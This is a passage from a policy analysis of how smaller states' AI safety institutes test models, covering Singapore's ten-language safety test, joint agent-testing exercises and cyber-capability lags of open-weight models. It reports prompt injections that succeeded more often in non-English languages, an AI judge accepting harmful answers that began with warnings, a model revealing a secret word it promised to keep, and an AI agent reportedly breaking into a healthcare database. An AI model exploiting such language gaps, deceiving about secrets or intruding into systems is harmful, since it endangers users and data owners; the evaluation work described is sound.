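Singapore built its institute out of the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre that received the S$50 million grant in the table. The institute's work on languages began with manual testing. In late 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had more than 350 participants in nine countries test four language models for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation Report on “Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages”*.

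Singapore also specialises in testing AI as companies actually use it. A model that behaves well in a laboratory may still leak records once a hospital connects it to patient files. In 2022, Singapore launched AI Verify, a testing framework with free software, and the AI Verify Foundation now looks after the tools. They include Moonshot, which runs sets of prompts on language models and scores the answers. According to the testing company Resaro, the foundation and IMDA also launched a Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched companies using AI with specialist testers.

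In October 2026 IMDA extended this work to AI agents. Its starter kit guides organisations through four steps, starting with identifying risks and designing tests (Telecompaper, *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*). Testers check which tools an agent used, what data it opened and what it decided, according to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026). IMDA also announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). Accreditation suits a small state because private firms do the testing and their customers presumably pay for it.

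None of this requires pre-release access, since a company normally builds its product on a model that is already on sale. But a government that checks whether a hospital's AI assistant is safe won't learn much about what an attacker could do with the newest models.

### The ten-language test

Singapore's institute led the best-documented test in this field, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the EU. In the months before February 2025, the group tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores for a "Model A" and a "Model B" without identifying which is which.

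The partners started with 699 prompts from public collections. Violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property had 100 prompts each, and privacy had 148. The other 251 were prompt injections, which try to make a model ignore its instructions, for example by tricking it into revealing a password it is supposed to keep secret.

People and software translated the prompts into the other nine languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Some languages got only part of the set. Singapore's institute then ran the prompts on Moonshot and had a third AI model judge the answers. Native speakers also judged them, and their verdict counted whenever they disagreed with the model. An acceptable answer had to be relevant and avoid enabling harm, so a model could pass without refusing.

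On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Results were generally best in English, but those in every other language were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result.

The gaps were much larger for prompt injection, where the safeguards were weakest. In the Japanese team's results, injections succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%.

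| Language | Team that analysed it | Result compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japan | Injections succeeded 63.7% v 26.3% of the time with one model, 33% v 23% with the other |
| Korean | South Korea | 98 injections worked only in Korean, 29 only in English |
| French | France | About 1 point apart overall; 8 to 10 points worse on injections |
| Mandarin | Australia | Worse with both models |
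| Malay | Singapore | Generally worse; no overall figure |
| Kiswahili | Kenya | Weaker; only about half of the answers to injections were acceptable for at least one model |
| Farsi | Canada | 21 answers unacceptable only in Farsi, on a partial set |
| Cantonese | Canada | No significant difference, on a partial set without injections |
| Telugu | Canada | Inconsistent; no overall figure |

An attacker with a translation app can write to a model in a language they don't speak, such as Korean, so the worst result across languages matters more than the average. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best other language with Model A and 14% below with Model B.

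Some answers passed only because the model's Telugu was poor. The Canadian team found Telugu answers too garbled to do any harm, and one model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. A model with better Telugu would lose this accidental protection, so the gap could widen as models improve unless developers also strengthen the safeguards.

The most useful finding may be that the AI judge missed more than half of the bad answers in a Japanese sample. Human reviewers rejected 111 of the 800 answers, and the judge had accepted 59 of those. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help. A developer relying on that judge would have needed Japanese speakers to find these errors.

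The results are still rough. The main figures come from a single run in each language, and one person reviewed all the Telugu answers. Translation also changed the meaning of some prompts. The English version of one asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a more neutral word for copying. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models on sale now. A later test of AI agents in nine languages used two AI judges and recorded more detail about each answer, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

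The work's best-placed reader is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, which cites the test in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Researchers also cite the joint tests, for example in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). No developer is known to have said that it changed a model because of the results, which would be stronger evidence of use than a citation.

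### Japan's guides and standards

The Japan AI Safety Institute mostly helps companies test their own systems. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists guides to evaluation, red teaming, data quality and responding to AI incidents. In September 2025 the institute released a free tool that turns the evaluation and red teaming guides into tests a company can run. About ten companies then joined a task force to improve the tool.

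The institute's staff also support the Japanese committees that deal with international (ISO/IEC) standards for AI, including one on certifying AI systems. They chaired the drafting of two related Japanese standards. Buyers and regulators may rely on standards for years, so this work can give a country influence over developers that would never share a model with it. The institute is not a regulator and issues no fines or approvals, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*.

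Japan's Cabinet Office explained this specialism in April 2026. It acknowledged that the institute had too few people and too little money to build its own evaluation tools or run its own evaluations, and had ended up producing only guides for companies. Outside contractors such as NEC built the free tool. The National Institute of Informatics made safety datasets, which the safety institute gave to other countries under its own name. These probably include the 48 Japanese privacy prompts in Singapore's test.

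Japan's government made the Japan AI Safety Institute the country's central body for AI safety in its 2024 innovation strategy (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). But the Cabinet Office found that it couldn't direct the national laboratories that had most of the expertise.

Japan now wants its institute to do much more than produce guides and standards. A supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion, 23 times the ¥380 million in the previous year's. The Cabinet Office plans for the institute to have 100 staff by fiscal 2028. They would test whether models can help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and assess new products from companies that have signed agreements with the institute.

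### South Korea, Australia, India and Kenya

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute. It has six safety evaluation staff, according to figures Lee Jeong-heon's office gave to ZDNet Korea. In Singapore's test, four Korean reviewers often disagreed about which answers were acceptable, and some changed their minds on a second reading. The team recommended grades instead of a simple pass or fail.

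The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives this small team a more formal role. Article 12 allows the science minister to run a safety institute that analyses risks and develops evaluation methods and standards. If a developer's safety claims looked doubtful, the ministry, which enforces the law, would presumably ask the institute's six evaluators to check them.

Australia joined the ten-language test before it had an institute. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources borrowed experts from CSIRO's Data61, a public research body, and four other organisations, according to the department's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*. The experts analysed the answers in Mandarin, the most common language in Australian homes after English. The government announced the institute in November 2025 and wants it to monitor and test new AI systems and advise ministers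 and regulators. That is a broad remit for A$29.9 million, and the institute is too new to have a clear specialism.

India launched its institute in January 2025 as a hub for research at universities and other institutions. The government wants research that fits India's languages and society, which makes language testing an obvious speciality for the institute. Telugu, the world's 18th most spoken language, was the only language in Singapore's test that is spoken mainly in India, but Canada's institute tested it because India wasn't a partner. With about two dozen major languages and a large supply of engineers, India could probably do more in this field than any other country in the table.

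As a member of the international network, Kenya has shared in the work and the results. Kenyan reviewers judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. They found a model that revealed a word after replying that it would keep it secret. The AI judge also failed to recognise a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

Kenya could have downloaded both models without joining the network, but membership gave it a tested method and results in nine other languages to compare with. The two models' Kiswahili scores differed by as much as 31 percentage points. The published report doesn't identify the better model, which makes it less useful to a Kenyan ministry choosing between them. There is no public evidence that membership has given Kenya access to an unreleased model.

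### Affordable tests and serious risks

Critics of specialisation can point out that an institute may choose what it can afford and then call that a specialism. Japan's Cabinet Office has more or less said this happened there. The language test was also cheap. The partners used free models and existing prompts, and the report lists only 46 contributors across the eight national governments and the EU.

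Cheap work can be valuable if nobody else is doing it, but the choice of prompts suggests that convenience affected what the partners studied. The set included 100 prompts about intellectual property and none specifically about biological or chemical weapons. A small institute that spends most of its time on such tests could miss the dangers that worry Britain and the United States most.

The Frontier Model Forum's paper partly answers this by treating language as a route to those dangers. A model's safety training can be less effective when someone writes in another language or mixes several, and an attacker seeking help with a pathogen could exploit that. An institute's discovery of such a gap is therefore relevant to biological risk, even if the institute tested only questions about piracy and passwords.

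An institute that specialises in testing models in its own language might find a gap in their safeguards without knowing how dangerous it is. Korean speakers can tell that a model has stopped refusing, but it takes a biologist to judge whether the model's biological advice would work. The network's joint exercise had a separate cybersecurity part, with more than 130,000 prompts and 40 tasks for agents, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Reading a partner's results is better than nothing, but it doesn't give a country people who can examine the next model.

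Events in 2026 made this weakness more obvious. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian healthcare database, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in September. Japan revised its national AI plan after only six months, with Claude Mythos and AI-assisted cyberattacks in mind, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). Singapore set up a taskforce on AI-enabled cyber threats. Neither Japan nor Singapore seems to think its institute's original specialism is enough.

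### A good reputation without early access

Singapore is the best test of whether useful work earns access, because it has done this work longest and developers know it well. In June 2026 it signed an agreement with Microsoft to develop ways of testing models, including in different languages, and to explore access to frontier models. Lee (2026) reports in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* that IMDA acknowledged Microsoft was not a leading frontier developer like OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft sells access to those companies' models through its cloud service, but a government can buy that access without such an agreement.

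On 14 October Anthropic agreed to hold technical exchanges with the Singapore government on evaluating its models. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, praised the country's "long track record" in testing. But Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the region, said the same day that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). He suggested organisations there apply to Anthropic's cyber verification programme, which is open to applicants from anywhere.

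Singapore had more to offer than its respected testing. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, had led a $30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February, and by Anthropic's count the country ranked second out of 121 for use of Claude relative to population. If Singapore still can't get early access, an institute with only a specialism to offer will probably struggle to get it.

However, October was an awkward time for Anthropic to promise early tests to another foreign government, because the White House had reportedly dropped its objection to early British tests only three days before. Japan's agreement with the company is a useful comparison because it dates from October 2025, well before that dispute. It covers sharing evaluation methods, developing tools and discussing where the technology is heading, but the Cabinet Office's summary doesn't mention unreleased models.

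So far, specialising has brought these governments meetings, shared methods and some influence over how others test. One reason it hasn't brought more may be that they give their best work away. Singapore publishes its software and prompts, so a developer can run the ten-language test without giving anyone else access to its model. The developer would still need native speakers to check the answers, but it can hire them.

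Developers also have less reason to want help before a launch with problems they can usually fix afterwards, such as a chatbot giving bad privacy advice in Malay. A gap in safeguards that lets someone get weapons advice in Korean is much more urgent, and few organisations have people who could both find it and judge the advice. A South Korean or Japanese team with native speakers and biologists could offer developers help that the UK institute would find hard to match.

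## How states pool, borrow and work around missing access

Singapore is good at testing AI models but gets no early access to new ones. A government in that position can share work with other governments, borrow tools and findings from people who have access, or study models that anyone can download. All of these help, but some only change whom a state has to rely on, while others leave it with testers of its own.

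### The network and its test of AI agents

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it in San Diego in December 2025 and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

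Members probably learn most from the joint exercises. The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States as a participant.

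The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Its staff therefore practised testing agents a year before they could require anyone to provide a model.

South Korea and Singapore also jointly tested whether agents leak data in a simulated workplace. Leaks often happened because an agent misunderstood the context or made up details, according to BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*. Some agents assumed a step had succeeded without checking. In other cases, the AI models simulating users misled the agents, which is a fault in the test. A team that only reads another institute's scores would be unlikely to learn how often such problems occur.

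None of these exercises needs an unreleased model, and the network isn't known to pass such models between its members.

### What the members agreed in February 2026

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which the members agreed in February 2026:

- Decide what a test is for before designing it.
- Describe the methods well enough for others to repeat them.
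- Choose between measuring a model at its best and measuring it in ordinary use.
- Check for faults, for example by reading transcripts of the runs.
- Report each evaluation separately.
- Explain the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them.
- Make the results robust, and give the uncertainty.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

Few people would object to these, but they have some practical value. One team may ask a model a question once, get a poor answer and call the model harmless, while another may spend a week improving its prompts and get an alarming answer. Unless both say which kind of test they ran, a third government can't tell whether the teams disagree about the model or only tested it differently.

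The members left five harder questions open: whether a test should start from a theory of how harm would happen, what to do first with limited resources, how flexible report templates should be, how to test whole products and not just models, and what information evaluators should share. The last matters most to a state that relies on other people's results.

In July, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for sensitive material such as test questions on weapons or cyberattacks and ways around a model's safeguards, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The exceptions are sensible, but they cover the material that a small institute would find hardest to produce for itself.

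The network met in Seoul that month and finished its first guidance document for evaluators outside the companies. It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model's best performance and debugging a test. France's INESIA added that teams short of time and access should work out which decision the result will inform, run a light test, and go deeper if it finds something. This approach suits a small budget, but inexperienced evaluators can miss a danger with a light test.

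The US center was less enthusiastic. CAISI (2026) called the February agreement a "preliminary consensus" and said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Other members presumably advocate for their own interests too, but the US hosts most of the frontier developers.

### The call led by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway published an appeal that goes well beyond shared methods. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) advocates mandatory testing before deployment, by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It also calls for countries in every region to have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", and asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross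 certain capability thresholds.

Press accounts describe this as a call for an international monitoring body, which is a little stronger than "explore".

Leaders of 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, had signed at launch, along with the president of the European Commission. The list stayed open, and the counts rose. Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By October, Uuk (2026) relayed a count of 20 countries besides the two leaders in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

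The appeal came largely from states that have to rely on what other governments tell them about frontier models' capabilities. Only four of the original 20 states (Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore) have their own seats in the testing network. Eight more are represented through the EU, and the other eight, including Norway, South Africa and Türkiye, aren't represented. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were not on the launch list.

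The American government rejected the idea within two days. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported. At the Security Council the next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei and Altman were at the same meeting to ask for international safeguards, and Amodei wanted common testing standards.

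The US administration seems willing to exchange information when it chooses the partner and the subject. In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with allies on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents.

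EU officials hope the midterm elections have weakened Trump's resistance. Uuk relays a *Financial Times* report that Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss global governance with Congress, though she expects it to take time. It may take even longer because Congress can't join an international institution on the president's behalf.

Without the United States, such a body couldn't verify much about closed American models unless the developers cooperated or the EU used its own powers for that purpose, but it could employ testers. The Institute for Progress's figure for a minimal US center is $26 million a year. Split equally among the 20 original countries, that comes to $1.3 million each, about half of what Kenya would spend if it matched Britain's share of GDP. Nobody has proposed this arrangement. The pooled team would still need models to test, but small states that can't pay for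 a team alone could share one.

### What the developers signed in Paris

Seven weeks later, nine governments and nine companies signed a weaker text. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Britain, France, Japan and Canada among the governments, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies. The declaration appears to be the agreement known in Canadian coverage as the Paris Call, although that coverage reported six states and ten companies. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI.

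The September call was for mandatory testing. In Paris, the developers committed only to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could refuse almost any request and still say it had kept that promise. The companies probably would not have signed without the softer wording.

The part on publishing results may prove more valuable. The signatories agreed to release the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods as well as results. They also recognised that the testing network can make results more accessible to countries in different regions. Publication is so far only a commitment, but if Britain and the companies fill the repository, a ministry in Sierra Leone, one of the signatories, could compare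 models without negotiating with anyone.

### Borrowed software

Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, is the easiest thing to borrow. A test in Inspect has a set of questions or tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a scorer that marks the results. Because Inspect handles the routine work, a new team can spend its time on the questions. Other governments and two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, have also adopted Inspect, so a tester who learns it in one organisation can use it in another.

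Inspect is open source, so a government that has downloaded it can keep using and changing it even if Britain stops maintaining it. But the government still needs experts to write the difficult questions, and institutes keep sensitive test sets to themselves.

### Borrowed findings

Britain has made bilateral agreements and statements on AI with the United States in April 2024, Singapore in November 2024 and Canada in June 2025, according to sources listed in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). A statement with Norway followed on 12 November 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK institute and AI Norway are to share good practice in testing and knowledge of what advanced systems can do.

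Norway's connection with Britain is useful for a country outside both the EU and the network. But it creates no rights or obligations, so Norway gets only what Britain chooses to share. Britain may not be free to share everything, because it works with developers under its own agreements. When the White House interrupted Britain's early access in September, any ally relying on British findings would have had fewer to use.

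Independent evaluators can sometimes examine models that governments can't. METR, a non-profit based in California, helped to test Mythos 5.1, which the UK institute did not get before launch. METR, then called ARC Evals, was also a partner of the original British taskforce. It measures how long and difficult a task an AI agent can complete on its own. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for models that deceive people or hide what they are doing.

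Any government can read what outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo publish, and some could pay them for advice. But evaluators generally see an unreleased model because the developer invited them, and the developer can invite someone else next time. American evaluators are also subject to American export rules, so they probably couldn't let a foreign client use a model that the US government had restricted. There are also very few such groups, and if 20 governments all depend on METR and Apollo, they will all miss whatever problems those two miss.

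Direct agreements with developers have been a poor substitute for testing. Singapore and Japan got technical exchanges with Anthropic, and Canada was allowed to look at OpenAI's protocols. ENISA did better because it received models, though it waited months for Anthropic's. An official with a contact at the company can at least ask questions when something goes wrong, but the company decides what to answer.

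### Testing the models that anyone can download

A state can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission if it has the computers to run one. How much it learns about the frontier depends on how far open models lag behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the best available estimate, four to seven months, but only for cyber capabilities.

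The institute matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it, then measured the time between their release dates. The first of its two kinds of test was a set of 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

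The other test was the 32-step attack on the range "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute generally ran each model ten times. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The institute treats this result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has many short tasks but few ranges. A model can also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill to carry out the next step.

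The best open model is four to seven months behind the frontier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was released. This puts DeepSeek's model more than seven months behind on long attacks.

A separate estimate by Lyptus Research, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, put the lag at about 5.7 months, which is within the British range.

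These tests are cheap to run. At list prices, one full attempt on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for either Opus model. But a government would also have to build such a network or persuade Britain to share its own.

### How much warning the gap gives

A closed model may gain a new cyber ability four to seven months before open models do. The British institute calls this interval preparation time for defenders, but a state can use it only if it can test the closed model.

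| What a state can test | When it can discover the ability | Time left before anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Before launch | 4 to 7 months, plus the days or weeks before launch |
| Models on general sale | From launch, with safeguards on | 4 to 7 months, minus testing time |
| Open-weight models only | 4 to 7 months after launch | None |

A state in the bottom row gets no warning from its own tests, since it can download the open model only on the same day as criminals. If testing the model and writing up the results takes a month, its government gets them five to eight months after the closed model's launch. The real delay is longer, because developers have a model for some time before they release it.

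Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the UK institute estimated that the length of cyber task frontier models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Length is measured by the time a human expert would need. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 1.8 over a four-month lag and 2.8 over a seven-month lag. So if a ministry finds that the best open model can reliably do an hour of an expert's work, it should assume that closed models can already do roughly two or three hours. Newer models have exceeded the February trend, so this estimate may be too low.

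The correction is crude because progress comes in jumps. Two of the largest jumps the institute had seen came in April, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The institute warned that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

A joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by the US center and the UK institute gave an early indication in July. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, which makes the gap by that measure shorter than four months.

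Kimi K3 did far worse than the most capable models on ExploitBench, a harder test of whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The test uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most capable models ran their own code on the target, the most serious result, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. A state that tested only Kimi K3 in July could have learned that an AI can take over a small, weakly defended network, but it would have seen no sign that AI can also use browser flaws to run its own code, a more dangerous skill.

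These figures are all for cyberattacks. The lag in biology might be shorter or longer, and the institute cautions against estimating it from the cyber results. Testing an open model also doesn't show how well OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards work, or whether their agents behave as they should.

### Judgement of one's own

A useful way to compare these routes is to ask what a state would have left if the other side withdrew.

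| Route | Who could end it | What the state would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Network exercises | Other members | Trained staff and tested methods |
| Inspect | Britain, for future updates only | A working copy |
| Bilateral agreements | The partner, or whoever controls the partner's access | What its staff had learned |
| Independent evaluators | The evaluator or the developer | Published reports |
| Agreements with developers | The developer or the US government | Very little |
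| Open-weight models | Their developers, for future models only | The models, the results and trained staff |

Joint exercises and open-weight testing help a state learn to judge models itself, because its own staff run the tests and have to explain surprising results. Inspect makes both easier. Bilateral agreements, independent evaluators and deals with developers mostly give a state someone else's conclusions. Those conclusions may well be better than its own, particularly if they come from the UK institute, but the state has few ways to tell when they are wrong.

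States that rely on testing open-weight models depend on Chinese companies continuing to release their best models, since GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are all Chinese. China's ambassador endorsed open-source models at the Security Council in September, but the companies could change their minds once the models become valuable or dangerous enough. States could still test the copies they had already downloaded, but the results would become less informative about the frontier every month.

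A small state would do best to check the test results it borrows by running some of the tests itself. ExploitBench is public, and CAISI reported scores of 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for Kimi K3. A team in Nairobi or Canberra with enough computing power could download GLM-5.2, run the same 41 tasks and see whether it scores close to 24%. If it does, the team has some reason to believe the published scores for closed models, which it can't test at full strength itself. If it doesn't, either the team has made a mistake or it has a question to raise with the British and US governments. This works only if someone keeps publishing scores for closed models. By November CAISI, the US center, had stopped publishing its research, which left small states relying mainly on Britain.
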